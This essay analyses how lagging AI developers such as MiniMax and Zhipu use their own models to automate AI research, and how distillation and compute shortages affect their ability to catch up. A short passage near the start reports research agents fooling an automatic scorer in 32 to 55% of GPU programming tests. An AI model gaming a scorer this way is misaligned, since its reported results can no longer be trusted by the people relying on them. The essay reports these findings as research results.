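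AIDE² used only closed models, with Claude Opus 4.7 rewriting the agent and Gemini 3 Flash doing the research tasks. Neither was its developer's strongest model. Srikanth and colleagues tried more expensive models for the research tasks, but at the same budget Gemini 3 Flash did as well or slightly better, so a follower may not want the best model for most of this work even if it can get it. The models never changed during the run, so the whole improvement is in the code, which Weco would keep if Anthropic cut off its access to Claude.

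For a lead to compound, an improved agent also has to be better at making further improvements. Srikanth and colleagues tested this by putting an agent from halfway through the run in charge of the outer loop. Its average final score over three runs was 0.780, compared with 0.782 when Weco's commercial agent was in charge. Results varied too much between runs to tell which agent was better, and more runs would have cost too much. AIDE² has produced a better research agent, but it has not yet measurably sped up the development of such agents.

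It did have the useful side effect of making the agents less likely to fool the scorer. On GPU programming tests, the starting agent did this in 55% of cases, the final agent in 32% and Weco's commercial agent in 39%. The outer agent once found a bug in a scoring script and fixed it instead of exploiting it.

### When testing is expensive

All these systems need an automatic scorer, which a person usually has to write, as *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) notes of AlphaEvolve. Writing the scorer can be most of the work. According to *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), experts who used AlphaEvolve spent many months finding out which constraints and scores would steer it towards valid solutions. The mathematicians Terence Tao and Javier Gómez-Serrano suggested most of the open problems on which AlphaEvolve set records and advised Google on how to formulate them.

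A follower who copies a published result already knows that the problem suits the method, how to state it and what score to aim for. The people who rebuilt AlphaEvolve knew all of this when they worked on the circle-packing problem. But a company that wants to improve its own training code has to build its own scorer, as Google did for its data centres with a simulator based on records of past jobs.

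Google can also run the same search with a better model, including one it hasn't released. ShinkaEvolve's code is open source, so Google can use its techniques for reducing the number of attempts. Once everyone has a good harness, the leader's remaining advantage is whatever its model and compute add.

How much the model adds depends on the cost of a test. Suppose a strong model's suggestions cost 10 cents each and one in 100 is an improvement, while a cheap model's cost 1 cent each and one in 400 is an improvement.

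| Cost of testing one suggestion | Cost per improvement, strong model | Cost per improvement, cheap model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 cent | $11 | $8 |
| $1 | $110 | $404 |
| $100 | $10,010 | $40,004 |

The circle puzzle is like the first row because a computer can check an arrangement almost instantly, so a follower can make up for weak suggestions by generating more of them. Testing a new way to train a large model is more like the last row, or far beyond it. In AIDE², a small example of the same trade-off, testing each rewrite of the agent cost much more than proposing it, so Srikanth and colleagues paid for Opus 4.7 to write the proposals.

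A follower that is short of compute is hurt most by wasted tests, so it has the most to gain from a strong model, but it may not be able to get one.

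## MiniMax and Zhipu use their own models to build the next ones

The people who rebuilt AlphaEvolve worked mostly on puzzles and contests. Developing a commercial model also involves messier work, such as preparing data, watching training runs and making software run well on new chips. Two Chinese companies report that their own models now do part of this work. In March 2026 MiniMax described how its model M2.7 had helped with the model's own development. In September Zhipu (also called Z.ai) reported that GLM-5.3 had helped make a related model run about three times as fast on Chinese chips. Both companies are followers, so their accounts give some idea of how far a developer can automate its research without the best model.

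### A day's work at MiniMax

MiniMax had an internal version of M2.7 build a research harness. The harness connects the agent to the company's data pipelines, training environments and computing infrastructure, and gives it memory that lasts across sessions.

MiniMax's main example is its reinforcement learning team. A researcher first discusses an experimental idea with the agent, which helps search the literature, tracks the experiment's specification, prepares the data and launches the run. The agent then monitors the run, reads the logs, analyses the metrics, looks for bugs, fixes the code, submits the fix and runs a quick test. According to MiniMax, this work could once have taken several researchers from different teams, and people now step in only for critical decisions and discussions. The company says M2.7 handles 30 to 50% of the workflow.

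A diagram in The Decoder's *Chinese AI model MiniMax M2.7 reportedly helped develop itself* shows the team's work as a repeating cycle of planning, development, analysis and review. The agent runs some stages alone and shares others with a person. People configure and steer the harness, even though M2.7 built much of it.

OpenAI had recently made similar claims about GPT-5.3 Codex. The Decoder notes that OpenAI's team used early versions of that model to find bugs during training, manage deployment and evaluate tests. MiniMax therefore wasn't far behind in using a model this way, though that doesn't show how much research each company got out of it.

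### A hundred rounds on an internal test

M2.7 also worked alone on the narrower job of improving a model's programming performance in one of MiniMax's internal harnesses. In each round, it analyzed failed attempts, planned a change, edited the harness's code, ran the tests, and then kept or undid the change. After more than 100 rounds, performance on the company's internal tests had risen by 30%.

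The improvements MiniMax lists are all to the harness and settings, not the model's weights. M2.7 searched for better sampling settings, such as the temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses each word. It also wrote more specific instructions and added a check that detects when an agent keeps repeating the same steps. A developer can try changes like these without training a model and keep the useful ones for its next model, though settings that suit one model may not suit another.

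A 30% gain from such changes is plausible. Kimi K2.6's score rose from 0.21 to 0.64 when Xu and colleagues moved it to a better harness. But some of MiniMax's gain may be luck. The company doesn't say how many tasks its tests included, or whether it measured the gain on tasks it hadn't used to choose the changes.

Suppose the test has 100 tasks, the model solves half of them on average, and none of 100 changes makes a real difference. The score will still vary by about 5 points between runs. The best of the 100 scores will typically be 62 or 63, which looks like a 25% improvement. With 1,000 tasks, the best score would be about 54, an apparent 8% improvement. Weco checked its agent on separate benchmarks, but MiniMax reports no such check.

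M2.7's results on 22 machine learning competitions are easier to compare with those of other companies' models. The competitions come from MLE Bench Lite, a test that OpenAI released, and each runs on a single GPU. M2.7 had three 24-hour attempts. After each round, it wrote notes on what it had learned and a critique of its result, then used both in the next round.

| Model | Average medal rate | Equivalent medals out of 66 |
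|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 75.7% | 50 |
| GPT-5.4 | 71.2% | 47 |
| Gemini 3.1 | 66.6% | 44 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 66.6% | 44 |

M2.7 won an average of two fewer medals per attempt than Opus. That gap is small, but the contests may be too easy to reveal a larger one. FrontisAI's small model later won 47 medals in a test of the same size, with half the time for each contest. MiniMax released M2.7's weights in April, so outsiders can repeat the competitions, but reproducing the 30% result would require the company's internal tests.

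### What half a workflow is worth

If M2.7 handles 30 to 50% of a workflow, Amdahl's law limits the workflow to between 1 / (1 − 0.3) = 1.43 and 1 / (1 − 0.5) = 2 times its original speed, because people still have to do the rest. These limits assume the agent's share takes no time, so the actual speedup would be smaller.

These limits assume that the percentages refer to time. MiniMax doesn't explain how it measured them, and an agent that handles half the steps may save much less than half the hours if its steps are the short ones. People's work also takes up only part of an experiment. Suppose people work for four days of a ten-day experiment and wait for chips for the other six. If the agent instantly does half of their work, the experiment still takes eight days.

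| Share the agent handles | Speed-up if its part takes no time | Speed-up if it is 4 times as fast as people | Speed-up if its part takes no time but chips take 6 days in 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.43 | 1.29 | 1.14 |
| 50% | 2.00 | 1.60 | 1.25 |

The last column is close to the overall speed-up of 1.15 to 1.2 that Greenblatt guessed for OpenAI and Anthropic the following month. The six days are made up, so this doesn't mean MiniMax had caught up with the two companies, but the example shows how automating a large share of a workflow can speed up research only slightly.

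If people's time is the only bottleneck, a team whose agent does half the work could complete twice as many experiments by running some at the same time. But that requires spare chips, which Chinese companies often lack. Reinforcement learning is also only one part of building a model, so doubling that team's output wouldn't double the company's speed.

### Getting 100,000 Chinese chips to serve a model

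Zhipu's report is about the more than 100,000 Chinese accelerators that run GLM-5.3-Flash. These chips do the same kind of work as Nvidia's GPUs. *刚刚，智谱首个 RSI 成果发布，10 万国产卡用 GLM 造 GLM* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet 爱范儿, reports that Zhipu took two weeks to get from the model's first run on these chips to serving all its customers on them. During that time, throughput, the amount of text the system can process in a given time, roughly tripled. The article also gives the figure as 3.2 times.

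The job was hard because the chips have little memory and slow connections between them, and the model has a new design and accepts images and up to a million tokens of text. The software was also immature. Some of the low-level programs Zhipu needed didn't exist, and engineers often had to guess at what the documentation left out, according to 凤凰网's *唐杰发文：智谱实现了RSI的最小循环* (2026).

A model first reads the prompt and stores intermediate results in memory. It then writes the answer one token at a time, reusing those results. A long prompt can fill a chip's memory while its processors still have spare capacity, so most of Zhipu's main changes save memory by sacrificing something else.

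| Change | Benefit | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Recompute some intermediate results instead of storing them | Less memory | More computation |
| Split the model's calculations across the chips in one machine | Less memory per chip | More communication |
| Store some results as shorter, less exact numbers | More results fit in memory | Some precision |
| Process images, read prompts and write answers on separate groups of chips | Each group can have the right number of chips | Data has to move between groups |

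An agent running on GLM-5.3 helped with this work. Tang Jie, Zhipu's founder and chief scientist, wrote that the company was still far from recursive self-improvement but that the smallest version of the loop already existed, in which the model optimises the system that serves it. In this case, GLM-5.3 was improving the system that runs a different model, GLM-5.3-Flash, so no model was improving itself.

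### What the agent contributed

Zhipu gave three examples of problems that the agent solved. One was a loss of accuracy on long texts. The system splits a long text into pieces, processes them on different chips and combines the results. Each combination added a small rounding error. The agent traced the loss of accuracy to the combining step by comparing different ways of running the same calculation. Flash Linear Attention, an open-source project whose code Zhipu uses, has since adopted the fix.

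Another problem was a delay in moving stored results between chips. The transfers should have run during other communication, but they had to wait for a lock in the Python programming language. The agent traced the calls from Python into C++ and found a place where the code never released the lock. Fixing it cut the overhead from more than 30% in some situations to less than 1%.

The agent also found that a program used for writing answers was doing the same calculation four times. It rewrote the program to run 1.71 times as fast, using an approach it had learned from public code, including DeepSeek's DeepGEMM. A follower can learn a lot from other developers this way without using their models.

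These examples explain only part of the threefold gain. The accuracy fix didn't make the system faster. Removing a 30% overhead makes the affected work about 1.3 times as fast. If the rewritten program took up a fifth of the running time, speeding it up would make the whole system about 9% faster. Together, these two speedups give a factor of about 1.4, so the other changes must have roughly doubled the speed. We don't know who came up with those changes.

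Accounts of the agent's role differ. 东方财富网's *智谱GLM公开国内大模型首个RSI实践* (2026) reports that the agent completed the design, debugging and optimisation of the serving system. 爱范儿 says only that it helped analyse bottlenecks, proposed improvements and made some of the code changes. According to Tang, people still set the goals, built the feedback tools and reviewed every high-risk change. Zhipu hasn't published how many engineers were involved, how many hours they worked or what share of the changes came from the agent.

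The feedback tools may have been as important as the model. Tang wrote that when the agent got stuck, it was usually because it couldn't tell why something had got worse, and rarely because it couldn't write the code. A 20% fall in throughput shows that something is wrong but not where, and a test of the full system takes hours. Zhipu's engineers therefore gave the agent tools that check whether a single calculation is correct, show where the time is going, and compare two versions of a program under different conditions. Each test is quick, needs few resources, and covers one small part of the system.

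An experienced engineer knows which of these tests to run. Building that knowledge into tools makes the job easier for a weaker model, as a good harness does. The tools would presumably help other models too, but Zhipu hasn't reported how Claude or an older GLM performs with them.

Zhipu also didn't compare the result with what engineers could do without the agent. The threefold gain is measured from the first version that ran on unfamiliar chips with immature software, and a good team would expect to improve a lot on that. The agent may have saved the team a lot of time. Zhipu's team has seen GLM do work that used to take senior engineers weeks, but it didn't say how long this project would have taken without the agent.

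### Why a follower short of chips gains more

Zhipu says that when it had finished, its cost per token and its use of the hardware were close to those of mainstream Nvidia systems. Much of the gain therefore made up for a handicap that companies with Nvidia chips don't have, because they can start with software that Nvidia and many outside programmers have spent years improving.

Even that comparison is hard to check because, as Alderson notes in *What GLM-5.3 Flash running on Chinese hardware actually means*, Zhipu didn't name the chipmaker or publish figures for throughput or power use. Alderson still sees a huge advantage for Western companies. The one usage figure comes from before Zhipu revealed the model's identity, when GLM-5.3-Flash handled over 62 trillion tokens in six days under the name Ox-Alpha. On 100,000 chips, that averages about 1,200 tokens a second per chip. But the total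 probably includes prompts, and reading them takes much less computation than writing answers, so it doesn't show how the chips compare with Nvidia's.

A gain in efficiency nevertheless helps a developer more if it can't easily buy more chips. Suppose a follower has 100,000 chips serving customers and 20,000 for experiments. If throughput per chip triples and the number of customers stays the same, it needs only 33,000 chips to serve them and can move the other 67,000 to research. It then has 87,000 chips for experiments. On Gan's assumption that four times the compute doubles research speed, its research becomes about twice as fast.

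If a leader serves the same number of customers but has 500,000 chips for experiments, the same saving increases its experiment compute by only 13% and its research speed by about 6%.

The follower's doubling is a best case. Chips that are good for serving customers may be bad for training, and a company with a popular model will probably use most of its extra capacity to sell more usage. But serving and training overlap in reinforcement learning, where the model has to write huge numbers of answers before the developer can reward the good ones, so faster serving also makes that part of training cheaper.

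Zhipu now relies most on this kind of training. According to Interconnects' *GLM-5.3*, the company kept GLM-5.2's base model and extended only the later stages of training. 吕 (2026) reports in *不卷万亿参数，智谱GLM-5.3侧重编程能力与网络安全* that the score on one test of long software projects rose from 46.2 for GLM-5.2 to 66.9 for GLM-5.3, released two months later.

Zhipu has strong financial reasons to make its systems more efficient. 雷峰网's *深度解读：智谱为什么要在 Infra 层搞 RSI？* links this effort to a compute bill of 30 billion yuan. In September the company raised 33.5 billion yuan and earmarked 60% of it, about 20 billion, for recursive self-improvement. According to 凤凰网, each GLM model will help produce training data for the next, build the environments it practises in, and improve the systems that train and run it, while people still check samples of the data.

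Zhipu's serving system won't keep tripling in speed. Once the software runs its chips nearly as efficiently as Nvidia's users run theirs, even a smarter agent will find only the harder gains that remain. For the gains to compound, Zhipu has to use the saved compute to build a better model, and that model has to find large savings elsewhere.

### How far behind these models were

GLM-5.3 came out in August 2026, about two months after Claude Fable 5. On Zhipu's own coding benchmark, it scored 34.5% at its highest setting, compared with 39.5% for Fable 5. One setting lower, it scored 31.4%, still above Claude Opus 4.8's 29.5% at its highest setting.

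PostTrainBench is closer to AI research. In this test, an agent fine-tunes four language models, which are then scored on seven benchmarks. *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports scores of 34.3% for the older GLM-5.2, 34.1% for Opus 4.8 and 30.7% for Fable 5. GLM-5.2's lead over Opus is negligible, but Fable's lower score suggests that the best general model isn't always the best at a particular kind of research.

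Neither company was using a weak model, so their experience is relevant to a follower whose model is close to the best public ones. We can learn little from it about a follower that is two years behind. The leaders' internal models may also be much further ahead than Fable 5 was.

### Other Chinese developers

MiniMax and Zhipu have described their research automation in unusual detail, but interest in it is widespread in China. *China races against US for AI's holy grail* (Chow, 2026) reports that Luo Fuli, who leads development of Xiaomi's MiMo model, predicted in March that "self-evolution" would be the biggest trend in AI over the following year and said that a practical path to it was already visible. *AI是如何一步步学着改进自己的？* (虎嗅网, 2026) describes a system called AgentX at Kuaishou, a video company, whose agents help propose changes, write the code and test new versions against the old ones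 on live users. Those users give Kuaishou feedback that no rival's model can supply, though on a product rather than on AI research.

In September, 35 Chinese researchers published a roadmap, *The Last AI Built by Humans*. They come from leading universities and technology companies, according to CNA's *Chinese researchers map out five-stage plan for AI to improve* (2026). The roadmap divides self-improving systems into five levels. People lead development at the lower levels and have less and less to do at the higher ones, until a system can create its own successors. According to Live Science's *Could AI ever build itself?*, one aim is to limit the rising cost of developing models, which is a particularly pressing concern for companies with few chips.

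The roadmap is a plan, and it doesn't show that anyone is following it successfully. In November, 虎嗅网's *递归自我改进* (2026) found verifiable gains from agents that revise their own harnesses, tools and memory, but only experimental evidence of models that usefully edit their own weights. One such model, with 27 billion parameters, gained 6.6 percentage points on new mathematics problems, but the same method either had no effect on smaller models or made them worse. In one study, verifying the changes also accounted for 75 to 94% of the total cost of self-improvement.

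### The missing comparison

Neither MiniMax nor Zhipu has reported how an older model, or the leader's model, would have done on the same work with the same tools, chips and engineers. Controlled comparisons are rare in the academic literature too. In *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) examined 90 studies in which researchers described their systems as recursively self-improving. Most tested whether the final system was better, but only 22% checked the results of repeating the whole process at least twice. In 26 studies, the researchers claimed to have a better method of making improvements, but only 4 of those studies compared the earlier and later methods from the same starting point and with the same budget.

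Chen and colleagues distinguish claims about a product from claims about the process that made it. A faster serving system and a better harness are improved products, useful whether or not the agent is getting better at research. To show that its research is speeding up, Zhipu would have to find that GLM-5.3 gets more out of the same system than GLM-5.2 did, and that the next model gets more still.

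It is also hard to know whether these companies' staff rely only on their own models. Zhipu clearly uses some American tools, since its model page for *GLM-5.3* describes security tests in which GLM-5.3 and two other Chinese models ran inside Claude Code, Anthropic's harness. That doesn't mean Zhipu's engineers use Claude for research, because Claude Code can run other companies' models. Anthropic has accused MiniMax of distilling Claude. If it did, even M2.7's own work is partly a product of the leader's model. And if an engineer designed a feedback tool with Claude's help and then gave it to GLM-5.3, a report on what GLM-5.3 achieved would not show Claude's contribution.

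## Distillation and a tenfold shortage of compute

MiniMax and Zhipu build models close to the best public ones with far fewer chips than the leading companies. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as the two combined, according to *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development. The essay examines whether a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute can make up the difference by using its chips more efficiently.

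A method that saves compute narrows the gap only if it helps the follower more than the leader. Suppose the leader has 100 units of compute and the follower has 10. If both adopt a method that triples what they get out of each unit, they have the equivalent of 300 and 30, and the leader is still ahead by a factor of ten. If only the follower can use the method, it has the equivalent of 30 units against the leader's 100.

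A follower can fail this test of catching up and still keep pace, because a constant disadvantage doesn't by itself make it fall further behind. Epoch finds that open models have trailed the frontier by a fairly constant lag. It also guesses, with low confidence, that Chinese companies haven't fallen much further behind the frontier, and that the reason is that the compute gap hasn't changed much.

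### Better ideas and borrowed ideas

A follower could try to have better ideas than the leader. DeepSeek has produced several well-known methods for saving compute, and a company short of compute has good reason to look for more. It can also take more risks, since a failed training run wastes less compute than a failed run by the leader, whose runs are many times larger.

Epoch nevertheless thinks this route probably favours the leader. Most of an AI company's compute goes on experiments, so the leader can test more ideas. Some inventions, such as the transformer, the design behind today's language models, also save more compute in bigger training runs. The leaders pay better too. Junior researchers earn about $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. OpenAI and Google, which both have a lot of compute, developed the transformer, the laws that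 predict how models improve with scale, and reasoning models.

Copying an advance takes less compute than making it first. When DeepMind announced AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, it gave only an outline of how the system worked. Within seven months a small academic team had built RoseTTAFold, which scored about 80% on a standard measure of accuracy, against 90% for AlphaFold 2, with roughly half the compute. DeepSeek's R1 is the closest example of a follower closing a tenfold gap in compute. Epoch's staff estimate that DeepSeek trained it with a tenth of the compute that OpenAI needed for o1, although the figure for o1 is speculative. But DeepSeek did this in the early period that Amodei described, when training models to reason brought gains for little compute.

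Epoch doubts that copying can usually do as much. A follower that understood a new method on the day of its release would still need perhaps three months to train a model with it, while the leader kept advancing. MiniMax and Zhipu spend much more compute on experiments than on final training runs, which they wouldn't need to do if they could copy the results. Leading companies, in turn, read the papers of companies like DeepSeek and can download their models, so much of what a follower publishes helps its rivals too.

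### Training on another model's answers

The third route is to use the leader's models, and Epoch finds it the most promising of the three. The biggest gain probably comes from distillation. A follower writes a large set of prompts, collects a stronger model's answers, throws out the bad ones and trains its own model to predict the rest, one token at a time. In the original version of the technique, the model being trained also learned from the probabilities that the stronger model gave to every possible next token. Paid services don't reveal enough of these probabilities, so a follower can train only on the text.

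DeepSeek distilled its own model, R1, by using about 800,000 examples, roughly 4 billion tokens, to train Alibaba's smaller Qwen2.5 models on R1's reasoning. AIME and MATH test competition mathematics, and GPQA Diamond consists of PhD-level science questions.

| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
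| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The 7-billion-parameter model scores 95% as high as R1 on MATH but only 69% as high on GPQA. Depending on the test, distillation reduces the initial training compute by a factor of several or several hundred. Epoch would be surprised if a student a hundred times smaller than its teacher could keep the same broad range of abilities.

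Distillation also worked much better than having a small model learn by trial and reward alone. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) compares two models with 32 billion parameters, one that DeepSeek trained only by reinforcement learning and one that learned from R1. The model that learned from R1 did better on every test, scoring 72.6% on AIME against the other's 47.0%.

A follower can combine the two methods, training first on the teacher's answers and then with its own reinforcement learning. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of attempts to reproduce R1, includes Skywork-OR1-32B-Preview, whose developers trained the distilled 32-billion-parameter model further with reinforcement learning. It scored 79.7% on AIME, practically the same as R1. So a distilled student can catch up with its teacher, at least in competition mathematics.

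The evidence for broad abilities is thinner. Epoch's main example is Olmo 3, a model from the Allen Institute for AI, which Epoch says beat the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training tokens. *Olmo 3* (2025) more modestly describes the model as close to Alibaba's Qwen 3 and "narrowing the gap". For models of equal size, training on a sixth of the tokens takes about a sixth of the compute. Epoch treats this saving as an upper limit on what distillation contributed, because other parts of the training recipe may have helped.

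The token count leaves out the compute needed to generate the data. In Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, Nathan Lambert, who worked on Olmo 3, writes that the team used millions of GPU hours to generate synthetic data. A follower that buys its data from the leader's paid service uses the leader's chips instead of its own. At, say, $20 per million tokens, 100 billion tokens would cost $2 million, which is very little for a company that trains large models. Lambert calls distillation "a shortcut to more compute for anyone", and a company that has money but is short of chips has few other shortcuts.

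### Sixteen million exchanges with Claude

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of distilling Claude on a large scale. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), they used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for over 16 million exchanges with the model. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, and the companies got access through resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the companies' prompts with those of ordinary customers.

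The last column below assumes 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, as Lambert does.

| Company | Exchanges | What it was after | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, politically safe replies | 2 to 4 billion |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Tool use, coding, data analysis, computer use, vision | 34 to 85 billion |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding agents, tool use | 130 to 325 billion |

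Epoch's more cautious figure for MiniMax is 100 billion tokens, still 25 times what DeepSeek used to distil R1. Lambert thinks this much data could meaningfully improve a model, but that DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would have made almost no difference to its next model. Even large amounts of data don't guarantee a gain. Researchers have often found that a particular teacher model's answers make a student worse, for reasons that are hard to predict.

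Some of this went beyond distillation in the narrow sense. DeepSeek had Claude grade answers to provide rewards for reinforcement learning. It also asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind finished answers, which would give a student model more to learn from than the answers alone. Anthropic says companies also use Claude to write tens of thousands of practice tasks.

When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours. So once a model is on sale, a determined follower may need only one more day to get access to it, even in a country where it isn't available.

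Anthropic based the accusation on internet addresses, account data and, in some cases, what other companies had seen. It published too little for outsiders to check the accusation, and it has an interest in the conclusion. It used the findings to defend the limits on chip exports, arguing that the rapid progress of Chinese companies depends "in significant part" on American models and does not show that the limits have failed.

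Others disputed how to describe the conduct more than whether it happened. In Fortune, Lichtenberg (2026) tied the accusation to a long debate about where fraud ends and standard industry practice begins. The White House later issued a memo on distillation, which a commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai interprets as an attempt to keep access to frontier AI aligned with American interests. American companies learn from Chinese models too. According to the investment firm Sequoia Capital, the American start-up Thinking Machines began fine-tuning its model Inkling with text from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. This was legal because Moonshot publishes that model's weights.

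In July, Michael Kratsios, the White House's director of science and technology policy, accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable to build a newer model, Kimi K3. He said Moonshot used an internal platform that switched between ways of accessing American models to avoid detection. Moonshot did not respond to requests for comment, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026). In *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, Lambert doubts that Fable 5 had any effect on Kimi K3, because the two came out close together. Moonshot could have used Fable late in training, but a few weeks leave little time to collect good data, test it and retrain a very large model.

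### Several times, but probably not ten

Epoch concludes that distillation can give a follower broad abilities close to the leader's with several times less compute, but probably not ten times less. It calls this a weak guess based on patchy evidence. If distillation makes a follower's compute go five times as far, a tenfold shortage becomes a twofold one. But leading companies distil too, and they can do it from internal models that nobody else has. If distillation also doubles what the leader gets from its compute, the shortage is fourfold instead.

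Distilled models may also be worse than their scores suggest, since a developer can choose training data that resembles the tests. For example, human voters preferred OpenAI's GPT-5 to the smaller GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time, but OpenAI's mini models often do much worse on tasks that require a lot of factual knowledge.

Reinforcement learning is harder to copy from another developer's model because the student model has to learn from its own attempts. Generating those attempts on its developer's chips accounts for most of the cost. Lambert therefore expects distillation to matter less as this stage of training grows. A company can use a stronger model's answers to get started in an unfamiliar area, such as difficult physics, but it must then go through a long process of filtering, retraining and reinforcement learning.

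Lambert also reports that the best teacher is often a smaller model, not the strongest one. Open research projects have found it very hard to improve their results by switching to stronger teachers. If that is generally true, a leader that withholds its best model but sells a weaker one may do little to prevent distillation.

Using less compute for the final training run also leaves the compute needed for experiments largely unchanged. Suppose a follower uses 20% of its compute for final training and 80% for experiments. If distillation cuts the compute for final training to a sixth, it frees about 17% of the follower's total. Moving all of that to experiments would increase the compute for experiments by only 21%. Distillation would save more if good data from the leader also made some experiments unnecessary, as it presumably does when a follower enters an area where the leader is far ahead.

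Zhipu missed its planned November 2026 release of GLM-5.5, its next flagship, partly because of better safeguards against distillation, one person familiar with the matter told Reuters, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). If that is right, distillation still matters more than Lambert expects. But GLM-5.5 has about 3 trillion parameters, four times as many as the model behind GLM-5.4, which Zhipu released that month, so other things could easily have delayed it. A complete end to distillation would be only a temporary setback, according to the newsletter Interconnected, and would hurt independent companies like Zhipu more than large ones like ByteDance, which have plenty of data from their own products.

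### Can AI labour replace chips?

A follower can pay another company by the token to run its AI researchers, so their thinking needn't use any of the follower's own chips. But it needs chips that it controls, or at least rents, to test their ideas. A chip shortage therefore hurts it less if more thinking can make up for fewer experiments.

Whitfill and Wu tried to measure this. They assume that research effort depends on research compute K and labour L according to

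effort = (γK^r + (1 − γ)L^r)^(1/r), where r = (σ − 1)/σ

Here γ is the weight on compute, and σ, the elasticity of substitution, measures how easily labour and compute can replace each other. If σ is above 1, they are substitutes, and enough labour can make up for any shortage of compute. If σ is below 1, they are complements, and the amount of compute limits research effort, however much labour is added. If σ is 0, each researcher needs a fixed amount of compute and can do nothing without it.

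To estimate σ, Whitfill and Wu looked at how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek divided their spending between compute and researchers. If compute can easily replace researchers, a company should buy much more of it per employee when it becomes cheaper relative to wages. Between 2014 and 2024, compute became much cheaper relative to wages, and the companies bought far more of it. For each 1% that wages rose relative to the price of compute, compute per employee rose by about 2.6%. That makes σ about 2.6, which means compute and researchers are strong substitutes.

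The second version of the estimate counts experiments instead of raw compute. A method that works in a small model may fail in a large one, so researchers have to test it at close to full size, which keeps growing. Whitfill and Wu therefore divide research compute by the compute in the company's training runs. Experiments became more expensive relative to researchers, because training runs grew faster than the price of compute fell. Yet the companies kept shifting their spending from wages to compute. They apparently couldn't replace the experiments with more thinking, and the estimate of σ is −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

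The two estimates use the same 27 yearly observations and disagree because they define the scarce input differently. Neither is very solid. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they set it at a third of training compute for every company in every year, the ratio The Information reported for OpenAI in 2024. In the second estimate, this amounts to assuming that the number of full-size experiments never changed, and Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that the result could be badly wrong. According to Epoch's figures, experiments used much more compute than final training runs. A higher ratio wouldn't bias the estimates if it stayed constant, but it would if it rose over the decade.

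The first result is also sensitive to how compute prices are calculated. When Whitfill and Wu used another method, σ fell from 2.6 to 0.89. They call this qualitatively similar, but 0.89 is slightly below 1, and compute and labour are complements when σ is below 1. In the second version, σ stayed close to zero in most of their checks.

The difference matters a great deal to a follower with few chips. The table shows the research effort of a follower with a tenth of the leader's research compute, where the leader's effort is 1 and compute and labour have equal weight. The middle row is an intermediate case between the two estimates.

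| σ | Effort with the leader's amount of labour | Effort with ten times the leader's labour | Labour needed to match the leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.6 | 0.46 | 3.5 | 2.5 times the leader's |
| 1 | 0.32 | 1.0 | 10 times the leader's |
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 | No amount is enough |

In the first row, a shortage of chips does little harm to a follower that can get cheap AI labour, but in the last row, no number of AI researchers would help it.

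Even in the last row, a follower could make up for its shortage of compute by training smaller models. In the second version, progress depends on the number of experiments relative to the size of the company's own models. A follower that trains models a tenth as large as the leader's can run just as many of these experiments with a tenth of the research compute. It would find better methods for small models as fast as the leader finds them for large ones, though its methods might not work at the leader's scale and its models would be weaker. Whitfill and Wu hold constant the ability to predict from small experiments what will happen in large ones, but AI researchers could get better at it. A tenfold improvement at the follower alone would cancel the shortage, but a leader with better models would probably improve at least as much.

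### How many researchers a small budget buys

AI labour is quickly getting cheaper. Epoch estimates that the cost of reaching a given test score falls about 13-fold a year, as summarised in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026). In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on GPQA Diamond for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna could do it for 0.04 cents a question.

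Suppose the leader spends enough on AI researchers to run 10,000 copies of the newest model, and a follower has a tenth of that budget. The follower can run either fewer copies of the newest model or many more copies of a model that is only as good as the best one was some time ago.

| How old the level of capability is | Cost relative to the newest | Copies the follower can run |
|---|---|---|
| New | 1 | 1,000 |
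| 3 months | 1/1.9 | 1,900 |
| 6 months | 1/3.6 | 3,600 |
| 12 months | 1/13 | 13,000 |
| 24 months | 1/169 | 169,000 |

A follower with a tenth of the leader's compute can match its 10,000 copies if it accepts capabilities about 11 months old. The wait may be shorter, since Epoch finds that prices fall fastest at first, by 75-fold a year. At that rate, a tenfold drop takes a little over six months. But *The Price of Progress* (2025) puts the yearly fall at only 5- to 10-fold, which would make the wait 12 to 17 months. The follower also has to keep changing models, because most of the saving comes from new, small models that match the old, large ones, and o3 itself hasn't become 700 times cheaper to run.

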